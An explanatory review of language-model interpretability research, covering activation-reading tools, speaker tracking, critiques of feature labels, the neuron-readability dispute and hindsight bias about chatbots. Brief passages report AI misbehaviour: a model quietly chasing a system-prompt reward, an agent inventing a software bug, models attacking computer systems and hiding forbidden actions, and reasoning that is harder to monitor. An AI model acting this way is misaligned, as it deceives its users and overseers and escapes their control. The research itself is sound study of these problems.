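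The most useful experiment for the dispute about mimicry may be the one in which the team removed the ten strongest word directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to output. The model still wrote fluently and classified text about as well as before, but in the strongest version of the experiment its score on two-step questions fell almost to zero. This supports the critics' view that fluency is poor evidence that a model is combining facts in this way, but it also shows that an intact model does more than produce fluent text.

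The lens can only show concepts whose names are a single token, and it doesn't show how those concepts relate. For example, a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show that the spider has eight legs. The researchers also can't make sense of some lists.

### Describing the activity in sentences

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tried to get whole sentences instead. They used two further copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser V, receives an activity vector h and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor R, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training reduces the error

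$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-R(V(h))\rVert^2$$

The idea is that if another program can rebuild the vector from a description, the description must contain much of the same information. A description could make this possible without being true or even readable, so the team first trained both copies on summaries of text and added a penalty for drifting too far from normal language. By the end of training, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activity.

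When Claude Opus 4.6 completed the poem about the carrot, the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The team edited that description to mention a mouse, a house and cheese, and used the reconstructor to convert the edit into a change in the model's activity. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped ending on "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

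In another experiment, a system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation) said that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and didn't mention the reward. When the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the model's activity and altered the activity to match, the model gave odd numbers much more often. Changing the activity in a random direction had less effect. This is better evidence than the poem that the description had captured something the model used, because the edit contained no hint of which number to say.

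The tool also helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another language when users wrote entirely in English. Its descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of the other language well before it replied. The team then searched the training data and found examples in which someone had translated the user's message into English but left the reply in the original language.

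Individual descriptions still often contain false claims about the text, such as naming a historical source that the text never mentions, although the general theme is usually right. The team trusts a claim more if it recurs across several tokens, and confirms important claims by other methods.

### Who said what

In the studies most closely related to conversation, researchers examine how a model keeps track of who is speaking. Chat formatting labels each message as coming from the user, the assistant or the system prompt, so the model doesn't have to work out who wrote it. But the label comes at the start of the message, and the model may need that information much later.

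In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the same text under each of the three labels and compared the models' internal activity. In 13 of 25 open models, the activity was clearly different when the text appeared as the assistant's own message, but similar under the other two labels. Seven of these 13 models could also correctly identify the message as their own, while none of the other 12 could.

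The team then edited the mark in six of the seven models. When they gave the assistant's message the values that the same text had as a user message, the models almost stopped claiming to have written it. The reverse edit made models claim a user's message as their own, though the size of the effect varied widely. The team also tested the edits in a guessing game in which one message announced that its writer had chosen the secret number. The correct next move depended on who had written that message, but the models weren't asked who had. In the models that could play the game properly, the edits shifted the choice of role in the expected direction, so these models use the mark for more than answering questions about authorship.

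The 12 models without the mark also use chat formatting, so a model apparently doesn't need the mark to take part in a conversation. These models may track the speakers in a way that this test doesn't detect.

Bogdan and Lindsey studied how a model keeps track of the people being discussed. They gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each with a trait such as bravery or patience, and trained probes to read the traits from the model's activity. While the model was processing one character, its activity also contained the previous character's trait, in a largely separate set of directions. They call the two sets the current and prior "slots".

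The same slots appeared when the user and the assistant took turns describing characters. One slot held characters whom the current speaker had described earlier, so its contents changed with each turn, and no slot belonged permanently to either speaker. The Othello network similarly recorded discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. However, the evidence from the dialogues comes only from probes, which can find information that the model doesn't use. In the team's other tests, the prior slot contained enough information to answer "Is anyone in the story tall?", but the model used only the current slot.

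In *Inherited Heads*, Das (2026) tested three audio models on recordings of six people speaking in turn. When asked what one speaker had talked about, the models described the right speaker in at most 16 per cent of trials, no better than guessing. Das then forced a hundred attention heads to concentrate on that speaker's part of the recording, and the models described the right speaker in more than 90 per cent of trials. Heads chosen by testing a text-only model on six written passages worked nearly as well, at 81 to 95 per cent. The audio models therefore seem to have inherited a text model's mechanism for selecting a passage. But Das supplied the position of the right passage, so this doesn't show that the models can recognise a voice or follow a discussion unaided.

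Models can follow discussions well without anyone knowing how they do it. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction*, Fukuda, Kano and colleagues (2026) found that language models working only from text beat people at predicting who would speak next in a meeting. The researchers didn't investigate how the models made these predictions.

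### How post-training changes the reading of a message

The Jacobian lens also shows a difference between a base model and the assistant made from it. In one example, a user said all their pain was gone after taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose. Before the message ended, the assistant's activity pointed to words such as "unsafe" and "dangerous". With a normal dose of 1,000 mg, it pointed to "safe". The base model's activity pointed to "pain" and "feels" in both cases. In nine messages that mentioned a bereavement in passing, words such as "sorry" and "grief" appeared more strongly in the assistant than in the base model while each was still processing the user's words. Both models expressed sympathy in their replies, so the difference was mostly in when these words appeared.

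Post-training doesn't seem to give the assistant entirely separate representations, though. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 represented an emotion with the same directions whether it belonged to the user, the assistant or a character in a story. This fits the evidence from persona features that the assistant is partly built from characters learned in pre-training.

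The readings of the overdose and bereavement messages were not tested by intervening in the model, but the workspace team also ran a training experiment. They stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to reply with thoughtful remarks about principles such as honesty. They then tested it without asking it to reflect. In one test, the model had to report on work in which an earlier agent had invented a software bug. The training lowered its average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppressing 176 word directions connected with ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's score unchanged. Training the model's replies to requests for reflection had therefore also changed its behavior without such requests, largely through directions that the lens could read.

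### Which of the four questions these findings answer

Most of this research is about how trained models work. Only a few results also help explain why a model needs a particular ability to reach low loss, or why training produces that ability.

| Finding | Question it helps to answer | Strongest test |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Mechanism, and partly why training produces it | Removing the heads in small models |
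| Othello board | Mechanism, and partly why training produces it | Changing discs on the internal board |
| Belief states | Why low loss requires tracking a hidden process | Regression, without an intervention |
| Recall, rhyme, addition and line breaks | Mechanism | Exchanging or removing features |
| Global workspace | Mechanism, and partly what post-training changes | Exchanging hidden words |
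| Descriptions in sentences | Mechanism | Editing a description and changing the activity to match |
| Marks on the assistant's own messages | Mechanism | Editing the marks |

This research does little to answer the fourth question, about scale. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did. Bogdan and Lindsey report that most of the models they tried, including some very large ones, failed on sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", which attach two people to one word, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded. Neither result would let a developer predict the size at which an ability will appear. In the study by Li and colleagues, a model's total size only roughly predicted whether it marked and recognised its own messages.

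Little of the evidence is about conversation itself. That part includes the marks on messages, the slots for people under discussion, the early reactions to a user's words and the replies in the wrong language. Recall, planning and counting are also useful in conversation, but researchers studied them mostly in single questions, couplets and passages of prose. None of these studies follows a long conversation to explain why the model accepted a correction, asked a question or returned to something the user had said much earlier.

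## Whether the findings amount to understanding

The studies of rhymes, line breaks and speakers each explain a small part of what a model does. Any of these explanations could be convincing but wrong, and even if they are all right, they might account for very little of the model. In October 2026, a researcher and a critic publicly disputed how much people understand. The researcher estimated that most neurons in one large model have a single main function, while the critic said that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how leading models work.

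### Labels written after the fact

To label a feature, researchers usually collect the passages where it is most active and look for something they have in common. They choose the label after seeing the passages, and some people would find a theme even in a random selection. The most active passages are also an unusual sample. If a feature is active on 10,000 passages and a researcher reads the top 20, the label depends on 0.2 per cent of the cases, all from one extreme. This can mislead researchers. For example, the feature that seemed to stand for green mainly served numerical colour codes.

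A label is better evidence if it predicts something that its author hasn't seen. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write short descriptions of individual neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- Another model read a description and judged whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
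- A simulation used the description to predict the neuron's strong activity token by token. Putting the predicted activity in place of the real activity repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.
- The agents wrote new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The third result is the hardest to get from a label that only fits old examples. The first is weaker than it sounds, because random text is usually unrelated to the label and strong activity is rare. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right 95 per cent of the time on both kinds of passage. Out of 1,000 passages, the judge will flag about 50 in which the neuron is silent and probably the one in which it fires. Only about 2 per cent of its flags would be correct.

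### What a random network can produce

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. If one test in twenty passes by chance, testing 10,000 spots would give about 500 false positives.

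*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem and some worse ones. The researchers tested BERT, a language model from 2018, with random weights in place of the trained ones, so the network had learned nothing. When they gave it 300 sentences from film reviews, parts of its activity still correlated with whether the review was favourable, and a probe could tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones better than by guessing. Random weights still turn different words into different numbers, so the probe itself can learn which numbers go with "awful".

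Sparse autoencoders have the same weakness. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues, who found apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights, possibly because text already has a structure of many sparse topics and a random network largely preserves it. Some features of trained models clearly do come from learning, but the average scores that researchers commonly report for a whole autoencoder often can't distinguish them from the rest.

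The remedy is to run the same analysis on randomised copies of the network. If the trained network gets a score of s, and B randomised copies get scores s₁ to s_B, the chance of doing so well without any learning is roughly

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b:\,s_b\ge s\}}{B+1}$$

If none of 20 random copies matches the trained network, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The comparison also gives a fairer measure of an effect's size. If a probe is right 80 per cent of the time on the trained network and 72 per cent on the random ones, training accounts for only 8 of the 30 points by which the probe beats guessing. In the paper's own test on probes, the comparison removed some false discoveries and greatly reduced the apparent size of other effects.

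Researchers can also randomise a single layer, shuffle the labels or use a half-trained copy. Each comparison rules out a different explanation, and most take little compute for a large model because they don't require retraining it. These comparisons are important for claims about conversation that depend mainly on probes, such as the claim that models have slots for the people under discussion.

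Defenders of interpretability can reply that the best findings never depended on a probe. Lindsey and colleagues changed a model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento" by exchanging features, and a network with random weights gives neither answer. The reply is good for that experiment, but interventions can mislead too. Researchers who can search freely for something to change may find a change that produces the expected output through a route the model doesn't normally use. This is more of a worry when a change works only at several times the normal strength, as with the swap of opposites for synonyms.

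### What a substitute leaves out

Because their substitute model was imperfect, Lindsey and colleagues included the leftover error in each trace as an unexplained part and tested their conclusions on the original model. Those tests support the conclusions they drew, but they can't reveal a step that the substitute left out and nobody thought to check.

A substitute that captures 90 per cent of the variation in a model's activity could still miss the part that matters most. In Anthropic's Jacobian lens study, the word directions made up at most a tenth of that variation, yet the model's answers to two-step questions depended on them.

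Even a perfect list of features would not explain the connections between them. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe the hope of reading a network like a computer program, with each connection meaning the same thing wherever it occurs. This is difficult because all the features write to and read from the same vector, which has fewer dimensions than there are features. Two features can therefore appear strongly connected just because their directions overlap. If they are never active together, the connection does nothing, but someone reading the weights would mistake it for part of a circuit. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections went unused over millions of tokens for this reason.

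Researchers can avoid the problem by tracing one prompt at a time, because connections between inactive features then drop out. But each trace explains only one answer. After tracing the question about Dallas, researchers still have to check whether the model names other capitals in the same way.

### Several circuits for one answer

The Dallas trace contained a route through Texas and a more direct one from Dallas to Austin. If either route were enough by itself, two researchers could each keep a different one, remove everything else, and still get "Austin". Each could then report a different small circuit as the explanation. A third researcher who removed one route at a time from the full model would get the same answer each time, and might conclude that neither route matters.

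*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and considers it a deeper problem than the salmon, because more data and better statistics can't solve it. To state it exactly, the paper treats an explanation e as a simpler model that has to answer questions q about the network. Its error is the average difference between its answers and the true ones:

$$L_\mu(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\,S_e(q)\big)\big]$$

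Here μ specifies which questions count and how often they come up, q(𝕮) is the network's true answer, S_e(q) is the explanation's answer, and D measures the difference between the two answers. If exactly one explanation has the lowest error, the evidence identifies it. If several share the lowest error, researchers should report all of them.

In the Dallas example, the two circuits have the same error if they are tested only on whether each can produce "Austin" unaided. But if the Texas features are replaced with California features and Dallas stays the same, the Texas route predicts "Sacramento", while the direct route still predicts "Austin". Swapping features is therefore more informative than removing them, and the result supports the Texas route. However, a swap can only compare explanations that someone has thought of. Even if one of them is highly accurate, an incompatible explanation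 might do just as well.

Some researchers would choose the simplest explanation. That helps when one is clearly simpler, but the two routes might be equally simple, and exhaustive searches of small networks have found many incompatible circuits that were accurate and as small as possible. Others believe a network carries out one particular algorithm, whether or not anyone can tell which. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* doesn't deny this, but argues that anyone who names the algorithm needs evidence that singles it out. The teams arguing over the Clock and the Pizza have found such evidence hard to get, even for tiny networks.

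The paper exempts exploratory work from its rules because that work is meant to produce hypotheses. This seems right, and it would be a pity if researchers stopped looking at odd features for lack of a p-value. The problem comes when researchers later report a hypothesis based on a handful of passages as a finding.

### Usefulness as a test

An explanation can be useful even if others fit equally well, so some researchers judge their tools by practical results. A Google DeepMind team reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful requests, especially requests unlike those in the training examples. The team then gave less priority to sparse autoencoder research.

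Single neurons have similar limits. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. When used to change a model's behaviour, neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

These comparisons favour probes and classifiers partly because someone has already decided what to look for and collected examples of it. Sparse autoencoders and neurons don't need those examples, so they may be more useful for finding unexpected problems. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models after further training. The negative results still count against the hope that a good list of features would make every other tool unnecessary. If the features were the units a model uses to represent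 harm, one might expect a detector that used them to do at least as well as a plain probe.

Tracing also often fails. Lindsey and colleagues reported that it gave satisfying insight for a quarter of their prompts, and even then it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. They chose the prompts and judged for themselves which insights were satisfying, so the figure doesn't mean that tracing explains a quarter of the model. Reporting the failures was still useful, because readers who saw only the successful cases could easily have assumed that the method usually works.

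### Whether neurons were readable all along

Sparse autoencoders became popular because single neurons seemed unreadable. Anthropic based its 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet on the superposition hypothesis, which would explain why neurons seemed that way. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that researchers had accepted this explanation by mistake. Cammarata had helped produce the early evidence for the hypothesis.

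The essay is nearly 26,000 words long. *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Sam Altman praised the essay and that a researcher at OpenAI called it a "major moment in scientific history". Part of the excitement was about safety, because people who could read a model's neurons might be able to work out why it misbehaves.

The disputed evidence comes from InceptionV1, an older network that recognises images. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a feature for cars appeared to spread into neurons that otherwise responded to dogs. They thought the network had stored "car" in a combination of dog neurons, apparently because it had run out of neurons, and that later neurons could recover it. This became the standard example of superposition in a real network.

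The storage interpretation implies that some later neuron reads the combination. Cammarata now says that none does, and that the circuit was ordinary generalisation, in which neurons build on related patterns from earlier layers. He never saw another circuit with that structure and knows of no published example. Another well-known neuron in the network responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report on the dispute, Cammarata thinks it detects a V shape common to both.

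He also retrained the network with later design improvements meant to help deep layers learn. The original had almost no readable neurons in its last layer, but 99 to 100 per cent of those in the new version were easy to interpret, with the same number of neurons and the same pictures. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest networks covered broader categories, such as cars in general, which split into particular kinds of car in larger networks. If small networks combined unrelated things to save space, the smallest should instead have been the hardest to read.

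This is good evidence about InceptionV1, because the two explanations predicted different things. Language models need evidence of their own. Cammarata's preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B counted "neuron poles". In current models of this kind, a neuron computes a number a from the vector h that passes through the layers, and adds a times a fixed vector d to it:

$$a=\text{SiLU}(g\cdot h)\,(u\cdot h),\qquad h\to h+a\,d$$

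The weights g and u determine when the neuron responds. The function SiLU keeps large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones nearly to zero. Because a can be positive or negative, the neuron can push the vector towards d or away from it. These are the neuron's two poles, and they may have different roles.

Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, a rater for Anthropic could form no hypothesis about the typical neuron in a small one-layer model, and a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and standards have changed since, so the rise to 90 per cent doesn't measure how much clearer neurons have become.

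Whether a neuron has one job or several depends heavily on the standard used. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this growth recursive generalisation and counts the result as one branching job. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated. But people who expect a connection can usually find one, such as a V shape in both cats and cars.

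Watching the neuron grow during training partly answers this, because a connection that appears in the predicted order is better evidence than one that somebody invents afterwards. Researchers could also mix passages from two randomly chosen neurons and ask the same raters whether the mixture has one main job. If the raters said yes a third of the time, the 90 per cent figure would mean much less.

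Cammarata warns that the figure depends on how one treats weak activity and what one counts as a single thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. For strong activity in the small samples he examined most closely, he estimates that closer to 97 per cent of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. He offers all these numbers as a rough guide.

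### How much of a model the strong activity explains

Weak neuron activity could still be important to a model's predictions even if nobody can label it. Tigges and colleagues tested this by removing weak activity from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each feed-forward step in such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. In this model, the chosen experts together have 4,096 neurons in each layer. When the team kept only the 320 most active and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero, the loss rose by 2.9 per cent.

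That is hard to reconcile with a network that spreads every feature across many weakly active neurons. But it doesn't show that each strongly firing neuron has one meaning, since a neuron could fire rarely and strongly on both cats and cars.

A 2.9 per cent rise in loss can also hide many missing abilities. On a loss of 2 nats, the rise is 0.058 nats, so the pruned model could have lost about eighty abilities, each as small as using the right pronoun at one position in a thousand. Tigges and colleagues also describe a way to restore reasoning by keeping more of the activity, which suggests that the average loss did not reflect all the damage.

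In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai repeated the pruning test on 23 open models, with the same limit of 2.9 per cent. In all four families of ordinary models, larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons, as Cammarata's supporters might hope, but a larger number of them for each token:

| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
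| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons that were active fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, while the number of active neurons rose about twentyfold. The number matters more for explaining a prediction, because 286,000 active neurons are too many to read one by one, even if each has an excellent label.

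The figure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also depends on which neurons are counted. Besides the experts that the router chooses, the model has a shared expert that is always on, which Tigges and colleagues did not prune. inneratom-ai found that the pruned model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons when the shared expert was included. When all the active neurons were ranked together, the model needed 12 per cent of them to stay within the limit. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had sorted the tokens before they reached the neurons. It is not yet known whether this is true of the model that Goodfire tested.

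Other researchers take positions between Cammarata's and the older view. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects compression in the vector that passes between layers but not in the feed-forward neurons, where she thinks overlapping features would cause too much noise. If she is right, neurons could be readable while the connections between them still have the overlap that Turner and colleagues describe. In a companion to their study of safety uses, Shone and Dunlap argue that neurons seldom add two unrelated concepts at once. Whatever the right percentage is, it looks increasingly likely that the field gave up on neurons too early.

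### Ninety per cent and 0.01 per cent

The critics cited by *Media Monitor* mostly objected to what people had concluded from the essay. Christopher Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) thought the essay would leave the public with an unrealistic impression. By his estimate, the share of the best models' inner workings that anyone understands is below 0.01 per cent. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture.

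Potts is sympathetic to the project. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, he argues that neural networks ought to be much easier to understand than living things, and that AI researchers should be as ambitious as biologists. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, so "hunch" is harsh but not far from his own description. The companion paper appeared three weeks later and supplied some of the missing measurements.

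The percentages in the dispute, and the earlier one about prompts, have different denominators:

| Source | Figure | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | About 90% | Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B that have one main job |
| Tigges and colleagues | 95% | Passages for which a description correctly predicts whether a neuron fires |
| Lindsey and colleagues (2025) | About 25% | Chosen prompts for which tracing gave satisfying insight |
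| Hilton | Under 0.01% | The inner workings of the best models that researchers understand |

The first and last could both be true. Suppose an answer depends on 50 neurons, and each neuron's label has a 90 per cent chance of being correct. The chance that all 50 labels are correct is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. If each label has a 97 per cent chance of being correct, the chance that they all are rises to 22 per cent. Real circuits may tolerate a few wrong labels, but even correct labels don't explain how the neurons combine.

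Hilton's figure is a percentage of "inner workings", which requires some way of counting them. No such count has been published, and *Media Monitor* gives no derivation. The figure is best taken as a strong opinion that almost everything remains to be explained.

ARC's research suggests how high Hilton's standard may be. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, including Hilton, look for a method that estimates a network's outputs better than running it on random inputs. Suppose a model does something catastrophic on one input in a million. Testing 10,000 random inputs would give only about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it. A good enough explanation of the weights might still reveal the danger. The team reports progress on networks with random weights and on trained networks with two layers. Even accurate labels for the neurons of Qwen3-32B would not yet pass this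 test.

Cammarata accepts that he has not offered a full solution and that it is unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. How much they matter is probably the main open question for conversation. A neuron for apologies and one for dates might each have a good label, but to apologise for giving the wrong date, a model has to connect the user's correction with its earlier answer, and the labels don't show how it does that.

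### Why two teams changed their priorities

By the time of this dispute, one of the best-known interpretability teams had stopped making complete explanation its main goal, and another soon announced a similar change. On 1 December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved over the past year "from ambitious reverse-engineering to a focus on pragmatic interpretability". The team would choose problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well and where its skills give it an advantage, and would measure progress by experiment.

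In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) drew on Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that could recognise when people were testing it. The most effective tool had been simple steering, in which researchers add a chosen vector to the model's activity, and more complicated methods had done worse. He wanted researchers to try their tools on objectively scored tasks tied to a specific safety goal, so that they would find out early if a tool didn't help.

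A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that the most important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for their use. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what mechanics and evolution would make possible, especially before they had the theories. The objection is reasonable, but a team that waits for a breakthrough of that kind may have no way of telling whether it is making progress with its current methods.

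Anthropic's interpretability team announced its own change in priorities on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) describes the team's earlier agenda as one "aimed at fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models" by splitting them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year, the team had turned to work it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also wants to describe what models do at several levels of abstraction, instead of always starting from the smallest parts.

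Lindsey gives reasons for studying models' internal activity that hardly depend on whether a full explanation is possible. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the models were responding to. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If people can learn less from the written reasoning, they have to look at the internal activity.

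Neither announcement shows that a complete explanation is impossible. A team may postpone a long project for an urgent one, and ARC is still working on general methods. But the two teams knew the methods as well as anyone, and they would have had less reason to change course if a complete explanation had seemed close. Their decisions are therefore some evidence that one won't come soon, but much weaker evidence about what researchers might manage in twenty years.

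The change also shows that "understanding" a behavior can mean knowing what in training caused it or knowing how the model produces it. The investigators who traced Claude Opus 4.6's unwanted Russian replies to its training data could correct that data without knowing how the model produces a Russian sentence.

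## Whether the result was obvious in advance

Many people who accept that nobody can fully explain how a model produces a sentence still find it unsurprising that models can converse. They say that very large networks trained on a great deal of human conversation would naturally learn to do so. Other people say that nobody expected it. Both groups already know the outcome, which makes it hard for them to judge what they would have expected beforehand. People who know an outcome tend to judge it more predictable than it was, a tendency called hindsight bias.

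### Fischhoff's experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this tendency directly in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). He gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described a war in Nepal between the British and the Gurkhas that began in 1814. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men but were fighting in mountains that suited them, and the British officers learned to be cautious only after several defeats. The students then used the passage to estimate how likely each of four outcomes was.

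One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence saying that one of the outcomes had really happened. Each of the four read about a different outcome, so three of them had false information.

| Outcome | Average estimate by students who read only the passage (%) | Average estimate by students who read that this happened (%) |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8 | 57.2 |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3 | 38.4 |
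| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3 | 48.0 |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3 | 27.0 |

Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, using four different events, which gave 24 such comparisons. In all 24, students who were told an outcome rated it more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Being told the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. On a seven-point scale, students who read that the British had won rated the relevance of the officers' lesson in caution at 5.8, while students who didn't know the outcome rated it at 4.3. Similarly, someone who knows that chatbots work may be impressed by the argument that a predictor has to model the speaker, and overlook how little the murderer's name in a detective novel adds to the average loss.

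A higher estimate can be justified. Fischhoff points out that a judge who had seen the Gurkhas win two of four such wars could reasonably raise the estimate after another Gurkha victory. GPT-3's success is likewise evidence that models of its kind tend to succeed. It is a mistake, though, to believe one would have known this beforehand. To test for this mistake, Fischhoff ran a second experiment in which he told students an outcome but asked them to answer as if they hadn't known it. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points higher on average than those of students who hadn't been told. In a third experiment, students guessed how others who didn't know the outcome had answered. Knowing the outcome raised these guesses by 8.7 points.

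People also misremember predictions they actually made. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Weeks or months later, the same people tried to recall their answers. For events they believed had happened, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had. Many events they had rated very unlikely did occur, but they remembered rating almost none of them that low.

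Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), Chen and colleagues found the bias among 890 people, with an average difference of 0.60 standard deviations. If the estimates follow a bell curve, a person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than one who doesn't in about 66 per cent of random pairs. In *Hindsight Bias* (2025), Seda and colleagues found no significant difference among 431 people in Brazil. Their combined estimate of the difference was 0.12 standard deviations, or about 53 per cent of pairs. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists another failure from 2024, but that study's title and result are so similar to those of Seda and colleagues that it may be the same study.

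Chen's team also repeated a 1977 experiment in which Paul Slovic and Fischhoff described scientific studies to people, with or without the results. People who saw the results found them less surprising. According to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, the difference in the new sample of 608 people was 0.40 standard deviations. So the bias probably affects how people look back on research, but its size is uncertain. The bias alone can't show that people who call the success of language models obvious are wrong.

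### What "it was obvious" can mean

Someone who says that the result was obvious may be making any of these claims:

1. Somebody predicted it.
2. People could have worked it out from what they knew at the time.
3. Most informed people expected it.

One person's correct prediction doesn't establish either of the other claims, since that person may have guessed. All three claims also need a definite result and a date. The result here is that a program trained mainly to predict the next token could hold a conversation. The date matters because this was much easier to forecast in 2021, after GPT-3, than in 2015.

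### Who predicted it

Claude Shannon connected prediction with conversation long before anyone could build a good predictor. In 1948 he produced text by choosing each word at random from those that followed the previous word in a book. One sample began "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer". The samples looked more like English as he used more context, and he concluded that a complex enough random process could satisfactorily represent a source of English text. In 1951 he described a test in which a person guessed a 129-character text one character at a time and got 69 per cent right on the first try. Shannon explained that speakers have an enormous unspoken knowledge of the statistics of their language, which also helps them complete an unfinished phrase in conversation, but he did not forecast that a machine would acquire this knowledge from text.

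The computer scientist Matt Mahoney came closer in 1999. He argued that a program which knew the true probabilities of human dialogue could pass Alan Turing's test, in which a judge chats with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. This is essentially the argument that a perfect predictor would converse. Mahoney concluded that predicting text is at least as hard as artificial intelligence, and he proposed using text compression to measure progress. He was right about the connection, but his argument did not imply that anyone would soon build such a program.

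The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had a similar idea in 2014. In *On being wrong about AI*, he recalls thinking that someone could by then build a much better chatbot by training it on all the text on the internet. He wondered why the experts weren't trying this and supposed they had a good reason.

Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le of Google tried something like it in 2015, on a smaller scale. They trained a network on film subtitles to predict each line, word by word, from the line before. The subtitles didn't indicate who was speaking, so Vinyals and Le treated each line as a reply to the previous one. A panel of four people preferred the network's answers to those of Cleverbot, a well-known chatbot, on 97 of 200 questions, and Cleverbot's on 60. But the network's answers were inconsistent. It gave its profession as lawyer when asked about its job and as doctor when asked what it did. Vinyals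 and Le thought the objective was partly to blame, because people usually talk to exchange information over a longer period, and predicting the next step doesn't capture that.

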